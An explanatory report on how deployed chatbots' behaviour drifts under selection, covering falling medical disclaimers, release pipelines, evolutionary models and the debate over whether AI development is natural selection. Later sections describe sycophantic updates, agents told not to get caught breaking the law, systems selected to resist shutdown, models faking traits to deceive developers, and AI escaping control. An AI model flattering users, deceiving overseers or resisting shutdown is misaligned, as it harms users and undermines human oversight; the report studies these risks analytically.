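# Drift in the behaviour of deployed AI systems under market and regulatory pressure

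## What does it mean for AI behaviour to drift without a decision?

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in one direction in how an AI system already in public use answers comparable requests, without anyone having decided on the overall change. The systems discussed here are mostly chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers update and replace them many times a year, and the answers people get change too. Some of these changes are deliberate. Others may come from selection. Customers, product tests, competitors, courts and regulators favour some behaviours over others, and companies keep the versions that do well. After enough rounds, this can produce a trend that no one planned.

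One example is the decline in medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models tell users that they are not a licensed medical professional and that their answer should not replace professional advice. Across 500 medical questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025. These averages need some care, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model tested, and one Google model from 2024 still added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. But the rate also clearly fell within one line of OpenAI models. When shown mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o added a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these counts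 whether anyone there intended the drop.

### What a deployed system consists of

The deployed AI system that users interact with consists of a language model and several other parts. The model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before the user's message. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Settings control things like how much randomness goes into word choice and how long the model reasons before it answers.

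Each part can change behaviour without the others. A company could remove medical warnings by retraining the weights, adding one sentence to the system prompt, or switching off a filter that added them. Even a setting can matter a good deal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The damage showed only when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, and it grew with the share of harmful advice. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful.

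### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. (Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) Developers start with a base model trained on a large body of text, then train it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals score qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour.

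The result is a candidate update, a modified version that the company may release. It often combines many small adjustments that developers have already tried separately. The company runs the candidate through safety tests and offline tests, which are fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talk to it. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. It compares the two groups' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and how much they use the product. Then someone decides whether to launch. If the launch goes badly, the company can roll back to the earlier version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in this way between May 2024 and May 2025.

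No stage in this sequence measures medical warnings unless somebody has written a test for them. A behaviour that no test covers can become more or less common at any stage, and the change can still reach the public. Even when a test exists, a bad result may not delay a release. In 2025 OpenAI used some of its tests, including those for made-up facts and deception, more to follow general progress than to block launches; it has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. Each release also combines many changes. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that it lets customers stay on an old version because, while most measures improve with a new model, performance on some tasks may get worse.

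### Snapshots and changeable names

A developer who wants to stay on an old version needs a snapshot, which is a fixed and usually dated copy of a model. Many model names instead refer to whichever model the company currently assigns to them. In OpenAI's developer service, the name "chat-latest" refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to that model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A program that used this name throughout the autumn ran on at least three different models, though its own code did not change.

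Companies' labels for model names give only partial protection. Google distinguishes "latest" names, which it repoints with every release, from "stable" ones, which usually do not change, and has given gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name. On 8 October 2026 Google retired that model and began automatically routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a firmer promise that each model ID stands for one snapshot whose weights never change, though some older models also have short names that point to the most recent snapshot. But Anthropic can still change the systems around the weights, including the safety filters and the logic that picks words, and it warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

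A pinned model's behaviour can change substantially within months. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares one pinned model's answers in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, while a closely related one had not changed. The model also reasoned before answering more often, rising from 59% of repeats in June to all of them in the later configuration.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) names these two situations "version drift", when the model stays the same but the company delivers it differently, and "product drift", when the name comes to refer to another model or to none. Facchini tested language models for bias towards some founders by having them decide how much to invest in startups. Of four models from September 2025, the providers had within a year retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini was using. The fourth was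 still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

### What counts as drift

Version drift and product drift are defined by where a change enters. Behavioural drift, as used here, depends instead on whether anyone wanted the change and whether it is part of a trend. The change must last, so a fault that engineers fix the next day does not count. It must also run in one direction, either within one system over time or along a lineage, a series of models in which each descends from or replaces an earlier one.

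Drift also has to show up in answers to comparable requests. If more nurses and fewer worried parents start using a chatbot, the share of answers with a medical warning may fall because the users have changed, even though the system treats every question as before. The definition also excludes changes within a single conversation. A chatbot that gives a warning at the first message but has stopped by the fortieth is reacting to the messages in between, and it starts afresh in a new conversation.

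The difference between change and drift is easy to see in numbers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for comparing version *t* of a system with the next:

*D* = Pr[ *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request from a fixed set, *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome it gets from version *t*, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome differs between the versions. For example, suppose the requests are 1,000 medical questions and the outcome is either "warning" or "no warning". An update that removes the warning from 50 answers and adds it to 50 others has *D* = 10%, and so does an update that removes it from 100 answers and adds it to none. Only the second update lowers the overall rate of warnings, by ten percentage points. A trend requires several such updates in a row.

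The word "drift" has several meanings in research. In population genetics it means a chance change in how common a gene variant is, which makes it the standard alternative to selection. Statisticians often use it for a change in incoming data that makes an old model less accurate. *RADE* calls *D* a measure of behavioural drift although *D* has no direction, and Kaplan counts any change in a model's stable tendencies as drift, whatever caused it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word for the variation in answers when researchers repeatedly send the same prompt to the same model. The meaning closest to the one in this report comes from research on information systems in organisations. According to Facchini, Pentland and colleagues found that drift emerges gradually from everyday routines and technology and does not result from a single decision.

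### Four sources of change

If a company's models give fewer medical warnings than they did two years ago, the simplest explanation is that the company decided they should. Companies do make such decisions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presented "fewer disclaimers" as an improvement, after users had complained that the previous model was overly cautious or preachy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists needless warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the faults the company wants its models to avoid, along with answering medical questions poorly out of excessive caution. Both documents appeared after the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured, so they cannot establish its cause. A company that decides to cut caveats in general may also never have considered the sentence saying that the chatbot is not a doctor, so whether it decided to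 remove that sentence depends on how specifically one describes the behaviour.

A side effect is an unintended change caused by one particular modification. For instance, a company might train its model to be brief and find that the model drops the warning at the end of each answer before anything else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real case, tracing the growing use of goblin metaphors across several models to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to answers without that personality, partly because developers reused the models' own output as training material. Safety behaviour can also change as a side effect. Kaplan cites work by Qi and colleagues in which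 further training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

Selection among updates can remove a behaviour without anyone deciding to remove it. A company might compare many candidate updates and keep those that users rate highest, when users slightly prefer answers without a medical warning. If each accepted update removes a tenth of the remaining warnings, the first lowers the warning rate from 26.3% to 23.7%, which few people would notice. After thirty-one updates, the rate is about 1%, although nobody weighed the value of the warnings and no single update removed most of them.

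When AI behaviour drifts without a decision, people still make all the choices that lead to the change, but none of them is a decision about the behaviour that changes. The choices may have been about satisfaction, sales or test scores. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update because the people who tried it had liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It is harder to say that nobody decided when a company notices a trend and does nothing. Staff who see that a system's warnings are disappearing and don't act have not chosen the trend, but they have accepted it.

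The remaining source is chance. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so even an unchanged model does not repeat its answers exactly. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of carrying a warning, a test of 500 answers will find warnings in about 7% to 13% of them in nineteen runs out of twenty. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Training also involves chance, so two runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave slightly differently. Unlike variation between samples, these are real differences between models. They can add up over successive versions, but nothing pushes them consistently in one direction. Chance is the source that most resembles genetic drift.

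### What would count as evidence

A decline in a behaviour is weak evidence for selection, since a decision or a side effect can produce the same decline. Showing that the behaviour correlates with something companies want adds little. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Selection for accuracy might have reduced the disclaimers, but developers might equally have removed them on purpose as the models improved. Newer models are also more accurate, so almost any behaviour that faded over those years would show a similar correlation.

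Records of the candidate versions that a company rejected would be far more informative. If released versions consistently carried fewer medical warnings than rejected ones, and the staff choosing between them looked only at user ratings, that would be strong evidence for selection. The evidence would be stronger still if the trend slowed or reversed once the company changed what it rewarded. Equal rates of warnings in released and rejected versions would count against selection at that stage, even if warnings declined steeply overall. So would an internal instruction to cut the warnings, or a single reward signal whose removal brought them back. Sharma and colleagues had no access to such material and say they cannot attribute the decline to particular updates or safety rules.

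## How can selection produce behaviour that nobody chose?

A population changes by selection when its members differ, the differences affect which members last or get copied, and the copies resemble the originals. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) drew these three conditions, usually called variation, unequal success and inheritance, from Darwin's theory in *The Units of Selection*. None of them requires genes, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents through culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total.

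A variant's success depends on its surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA molecules in a test tube. When a chemical in the mixture hindered copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the resistant variant multiplies about a thousandfold in twenty minutes and the ordinary type about thirtyfold. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage.

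Commercial AI can meet all three conditions for selection. Variation comes from a company's candidate updates and from differences between rival companies' models. Success is unequal because companies launch some versions and drop others, and users prefer some products to others. Inheritance occurs because a new version often starts from the weights, training data or methods of the previous one.

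Inheritance is the easiest condition to overlook. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, stresses that selection can act on traits that offspring do not inherit, in which case nothing evolves. Suppose a chatbot wins an A/B test because of one friendly sentence in its system prompt. If the company writes a new prompt for the next model, that model does not inherit the friendliness. If the company instead trains the next model on answers the chatbot gave under the old prompt, the friendliness becomes part of the new model's weights.

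Selection can change how AI systems behave even if the systems have no aims. For example, a medical warning can disappear from a model's answers without the model being selfish. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) go further in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warning that natural selection among AIs may lead to selfish traits.

### Five places where selection can act

During training, the competing variants are the model's own answers, and the reward signal favours some kinds over others. Suppose a model adds a warning to half its medical answers, and the signal scores answers without one slightly higher. If each training step raises the odds of leaving the warning out by 1%, after 500 steps the model includes it in fewer than one in a hundred of those answers. When a single new signal changes behaviour within one training run, as with OpenAI's goblin metaphors, the change is a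 side effect, and removing the signal should stop training from reinforcing it. The change becomes a trend by selection when the rewards used for successive releases favour the same behaviour.

Selection happens again when a company chooses among candidate updates. This choice can select differences that no reward signal created, including accidental ones between two training runs with the same recipe. Staff compare the candidates on the measures they have, so the update they choose also brings traits they didn't measure.

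Users who switch between products change the mix of answers the public receives, even if no product changes. Imagine two chatbots that each answer half of all medical questions, one adding a warning to 20% of its answers and the other to 5%. Overall, 12.5% of answers carry a warning. If the first chatbot's share of questions falls to a fifth, that figure drops to 8%. This alone is not behavioural drift, because neither chatbot has changed. It can lead to drift if the company losing users responds by making its next model more like the popular one.

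Funding determines which companies can train another model. A company can lose money for years as long as investors cover the losses, so during that time its survival depends more on them than on its customers. If it closes, its line of models usually ends too. Behaviours that neither investors nor customers thought about, such as a careful way of answering medical questions, disappear with those models unless somebody has copied them.

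Rivals can copy each other by imitating a feature they have seen or by training their own model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. A company that wants its model to explain medicine as well as a rival's might train it on a million of the rival model's answers. Its model would also pick up the rival's tone, usual answer length and habit of including or omitting warnings, even if nobody at the company had noticed them. Copying also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because when five companies' models change in the same direction, they may be repeating a change that began at one of them.

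These forms of selection can work against each other. Lewontin gives the example of a variant found in the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the variant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a cell that contains only the variant dies. The mixture persists because selection among whole organisms counteracts selection among particles. Similarly, a reward signal might favour ever more confident medical answers while lawsuits or lost customers harm the companies that give them. The outcome then depends on which pressure is stronger and how quickly each one acts.

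### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

A popular version of a chatbot has thousands of traits, and only some of them made it popular. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in a 1984 book with a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. The round marbles are all red and the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* red marbles but no selection *for* redness, because the filter works by shape.

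*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it survive and reproduce better on average, whatever the reason. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Evolution favoured animals whose hearts did both, but only the pumping helped them survive, so there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping alone.

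The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one selection was for, because natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that a claim about what selection was for is a claim about causes, and that experiments can separate causes even when the traits always occur together in nature. A biologist could muffle the noise of a heart that still pumps, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal.

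A company can run the same kind of experiment on flattery. Staff take a set of flattering answers, delete the compliments, change nothing else and ask users to rate both versions. If the ratings drop, the company's tests select for flattery, even if everyone who works there dislikes it, and later tests will tend to bring the compliments back each time someone removes them. If the ratings stay the same, flattery is a correlated trait that came with something else users like, perhaps a warm tone, and the company can remove the compliments without reducing user satisfaction.

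### Choosing the best of ten

Even a weak correlation can produce a large change. Suppose a company prepares ten candidate updates, measures user satisfaction with each, and launches the one that scores highest. Nobody measures flattery, but across the candidates it correlates with satisfaction at 0.2, which means that differences in satisfaction account for only 4% of the variation in flattery.

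It helps to measure both traits in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If the candidates follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average, and the best of ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above it on average. The expected rise in flattery is the correlation times this lead:

0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 standard deviations

The company then prepares ten new candidates that vary around the winner and repeats the procedure. Each round raises flattery by another 0.31 standard deviations, for a total of about 3.1 after ten rounds. A version at that level would be more flattering than about 999 in every 1,000 candidates from the first round.

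The 3.1 is an average over many companies doing the same thing, and a single company's path would be much less regular. In any one round, the winner has almost a 40% chance of being less flattering than the version it replaces. Over ten rounds, these chance differences spread the companies out by about 3.1 standard deviations, as much as the trend, and roughly one company in six ends up with a less flattering system than it started with. The trend grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so after forty rounds only about one company in forty would still be below its starting point. One company's record over a few updates is therefore poor evidence for or against selection.

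Testing more candidates speeds up the change, but not by much. Flattery rises by 0.11 per round with two candidates, 0.31 with ten and 0.50 with a hundred. Starting each round from the last winner matters far more. If the company tested ten candidates but went back to the original model every time, flattery would stay about 0.31 above the starting point however many rounds it ran.

Selection also stops increasing flattery if the candidates no longer differ in it. This may happen when the model is already about as flattering as it can be, or when every candidate comes from training data with the same tone. The correlation between flattery and satisfaction can also change. Users who enjoy a little praise may find a lot of it tiresome, and beyond that point, choosing candidates by the same satisfaction score would reduce flattery.

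The company can also check for flattery directly. In this example, it measures flattery and subtracts 0.2 times the result from each candidate's satisfaction score before choosing. The adjusted score has no correlation with flattery, so flattery stays level on average. The winner's satisfaction is only slightly lower, at 1.51 standard deviations above the mean compared with 1.54 without the check. However, it is hard to know in advance that flattery is the trait to measure.

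### Traits that change together

Animal breeders have long faced the same problem, and their basic rule for a single trait is the breeder's equation. The change in the next generation equals the parents' lead over the whole population multiplied by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that passes to offspring (Rogers 2023, *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*). If a farmer breeds only from cows that give ten litres more than the herd average, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation gives three litres more. The best-of-ten example assumes that the whole lead carries over, but the rise per round would be smaller if part of a winner's flattery came from a temporary setting.

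In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for studying selection on several traits at once, built around this equation:

response = *G* × *β*

The response is the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. *G* is a table of inherited variation. Its diagonal entries measure how much each trait varies, and its other entries measure how much two traits vary together. If one of these other entries is negative, individuals with more of one trait tend to have less of the other. The selection gradient, *β*, gives the change in relative success when each trait increases by one unit and all the others stay the same.

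For a chatbot, let one trait be brevity and the other the frequency of medical warnings, each in some convenient unit. Shorter answers tend to leave out the warning, so the two vary in opposite directions. Users reward brevity and do not care about warnings:

*G* = [[4, −2], [−2, 3]] and *β* = (0.5, 0)

Change in brevity: 4 × 0.5 + (−2) × 0 = 2

Change in warnings: (−2) × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = −1

Warnings fall by one unit although no user objects to them. They would fall even if users liked them slightly: a gradient of 0.2 for warnings still gives a change of −0.4. Warnings hold steady only at a gradient of one third, and brevity then rises by 1.33 instead of 2. Holding one trait steady reduces the gain in the other by more here than in the flattery example because the two traits are more closely connected.

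Lande and Arnold found a similar conflict in real animals. After a storm on Lake Michigan, Arnold collected 94 bugs from the shore, 39 of them alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) reports that among bugs whose other measurements were the same, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. Yet the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average than the population before the storm, because bugs with large thoraxes usually had long wings, which were a serious disadvantage. Someone who tracked only the average thorax would have got the direction of selection wrong. Someone who saw medical warnings decline could make the same mistake by concluding that users dislike them.

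The equation can also divide a change into direct and indirect parts. Arnold compared garter snakes from the Californian coast with inland snakes, which have more vertebrae. According to Holsinger, direct selection explains 91% of the difference in body vertebrae but only 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae, with the other 49% due to selection on body vertebrae.

Such calculations assume that *G* stays the same over the whole period and that selection, not chance, produced the difference. The first assumption is doubtful for AI because a new base model or training method can change which behaviours go together. A company that measured the connection between brevity and warnings in spring might find a different one in autumn. Estimating *G* also requires measuring the traits of many versions, including those never released to the public.

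### Companies and laboratories

Economists used selection to explain unplanned change long before chatbots existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that companies cannot really maximise profit, because they do not know in advance what their actions will bring. They survive if they make some profit, whether through skill or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

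Another of his examples is closer to AI. Wages rise, and every business owner tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Companies that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average company comes to use less labour. The owners all told the truth, but a researcher relying on the interviews would have missed the change. Employees of AI companies could likewise say truthfully that they never decided to cut medical warnings, even if the warnings became less common across the industry.

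Alchian accepted that people act with purpose. But companies also copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common, often without knowing which part of it mattered, and they sometimes hit on something new by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. He also warned that survival can be due to chance. If a million pairs of people tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players were level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A habit that has survived many model updates may also have lasted by chance.

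Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, applied this kind of reasoning in computer simulations. The simulated companies follow existing decision rules, or routines, and search for better ones by inventing them or imitating other companies. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, these routines act as the genes of the firm. The most profitable companies tended to drive out the rest because success made further success more likely. This tendency was weaker when companies searched mainly by imitation. An AI company's routines include how it weighs its reward signals and which test results can stop a launch. A rule such as "release whichever version users rate highest" can spread because it brings in customers, and every company that adopts it then misses the same problems.

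The most detailed precedent is *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which examines whether rewarding scientists for publishing could make their methods worse even if nobody cheated. It simulates 100 laboratories that differ in effort, meaning how carefully they work. Careful labs start fewer studies but produce fewer false positives, which are results that support a false hypothesis. In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept positive new findings but never negative ones.

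After each time step the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and lets the one with the most credit from publications found a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change, and no lab changes its own methods to get ahead.

The model's formulas show why selection favours careless labs. A lab at the starting level of effort, 75 on a scale from 1 to 100, begins a study in about 63% of time steps. It detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones, so it produces about eight publishable findings per hundred steps. A lab with the lowest possible effort begins a study at every step and wrongly supports two thirds of false hypotheses, so it produces 68. About 88% of those findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful lab. If journals published negative results on equal terms, the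 careless lab would still publish 1.6 times as many results as the careful one, down from almost nine times as many.

When effort could evolve, it fell, and the share of false findings rose. Smaldino and McElreath then made labs repeat published studies, and penalised a lab whose finding failed to replicate by a hundred times the value of the original paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, only more slowly. Some careless labs always escaped detection, and they founded the new labs. Smaldino and McElreath's *Correction to ‘The natural selection of bad science’* (2023) reports a coding error in the runs where labs could also evolve how often they replicate. Fixing the error did not change the paper's conclusions.

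Smaldino and McElreath's simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it shaped real science. To test that, they examined 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals for better methods. They consider the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Scientists who knowingly cut corners to publish more would produce the same pattern, and Smaldino and McElreath think both selection and deliberate corner-cutting probably contributed. Unlike real scientists and AI companies, their simulated labs also cannot notice the decline and change the rules that cause it.

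## Is AI under natural selection, or do people still control what is selected?

Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether AI development is a form of natural selection, given that people can notice and correct harmful trends. The debate appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Most of it concerns future systems that might harm or displace people, but it is also relevant to today's chatbots because it depends on how much people control when they choose between AI systems.

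### Competition and selfishness

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) started the dispute by arguing that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selection may dominate because competition among companies and among armed forces weakens the safety measures that would otherwise restrain selection. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers build unselfish ones.

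Selfishness here means behaviour that helps a system's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. By this definition, a program that takes over a task and puts someone out of work has often behaved selfishly. A chatbot has also behaved selfishly if it charms its users so much that they protest when the company wants to shut it down.

Suppose two companies use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to run their marketing. The first company tells its agent never to break the law, and the second tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones. Usually this makes no difference, but when breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect, the second agent earns more, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that are hard to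 switch off, that gain resources, or that only seem useful. Of these traits, seeming useful is the closest to what current products do. People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe is true, so their ratings also favour answers that repeat their mistakes.

To argue that competition has already reduced safety, Hendrycks compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody wrote down what it had learned. Developers discovered some abilities of large language models only after releasing them. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but they largely knew they were doing so, which makes this a poor example of selection working unnoticed. The systems also aren't necessarily selfish because they are opaque.

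Hendrycks argues that AI is under natural selection even though people decide which systems to build and keep, because competition leaves them little choice. A manager who picks the safer and slower of two agents may lose customers to a company that picks the other, so managers mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and it isn't useful to separate natural from artificial selection. Hendrycks accepts that selection would be weak if systems changed slowly, differed little or faced little competition, and that worldwide coordination could prevent it.

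To show that selection works outside biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970. For a trait that successors inherit without bias, it reads:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Here *z* is the trait and *w* is the number of successors each version leaves. Cov, the covariance, is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of AI systems score 8 out of 10 for obedience and half score 4, for an average of 6. If the obedient systems leave one successor each and the less obedient ones leave three, the covariance is −2 and the average of *w* is 2, so average obedience falls by one point to 5. If the obedient systems leave three successors each and the less obedient ones leave one, it rises to 7.

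The calculation is the same whether a committee, a million customers or the programs themselves determine how many successors each version leaves. Whether AI will become selfish therefore depends on which versions leave more successors, and showing that AI meets Lewontin's conditions is not enough to show that it will. Hendrycks's critics begin with this point.

### Domesticated AI

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but denies that AI will therefore become selfish. It accuses Hendrycks of switching between definitions of selection. To show that AI is under natural selection, he counts any process in which some inherited traits spread more than others, but his prediction that AI will become selfish relies on blind selection, which nobody guides.

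In 2009, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing evolving populations along several scales instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring resemble their parents closely but not perfectly, small inherited changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread without mutating.

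AI development is also far from a typical case of natural selection. Companies borrow methods from each other, so a model has many "parents". They often replace a whole design at once, and their engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens when lineages become this tangled. That may be true of complex adaptations that build up slowly, but simple habits can still spread by copying.

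Boudry and Friederich consider the most important scale to be how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially the choice of what survives. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI models clearly meet this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Domestication can also favour unselfish behaviour. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to similarly try to weed out AI systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power.

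They add that a domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. So the comparison supports only the limited conclusion that AI systems will tend to have the traits their selectors want.

A clever model might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require models to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers ever reacting effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. Their answer is a good objection to Hendrycks's account of how selfishness arises, but it does not show that developers would notice deception that arose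 in some other way. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out catastrophes from such deception.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral". If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied and competed for computing power, blind selection could make them as ruthless as wild animals.

Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. If they are right, breeding selfishness out of AI would not make it harmless, so domestication is less reassuring than it looks.

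### What customers can select

Even well-meaning developers might select dangerous systems if they had to keep up with careless rivals. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode safety standards.

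In a March 2026 post, the economist Tyler Cowen also treated consumers as selectors of AI systems. But consumers can select only for differences they notice. A plane crash is public and investigators usually find the cause, but someone who gets a confident medical answer without a warning rarely learns that an earlier version would have included one, and may well prefer the shorter answer. Market pressure could therefore make chatbots better at everyday tasks but worse in ways users can't see.

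Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft. It has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand its inner workings far less well. They think neither problem makes AI likely to become selfish.

Boudry's later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, which means AI that behaves as its developers intend. Newer models do score better on alignment tests, but rising scores alone don't show that domestication has succeeded. Scores would also rise if companies kept whichever versions passed the tests, including versions with faults that the tests miss.

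### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate in PNAS began with *Evolvable AI*, in which two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) warned that AI systems might soon be able to evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They believe some research is heading towards AI that evolves freely, though they do not think this is happening already.

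Their examples range from Tierra, a closed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory, to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves agents that write software. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, without anyone designing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the tasks. People did set the criterion, but anything else that helped an agent pass the tests, such as a shortcut nobody had thought of, would survive along with its programming skill.

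Müller and colleagues find the comparison between AI and domestic animals falsely reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades, now far outplay every grandmaster, and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has many more ways to get out of control, so chess computers are weak evidence about whether such agents can be controlled.

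Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, then modify it and pass it on. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, bred crops and dogs without any central plan. He adds that this variety makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one dangerous type. That holds only to the extent that preferences differ. If most users like praise and short answers, their separate choices will favour those traits just as a single breeder's would.

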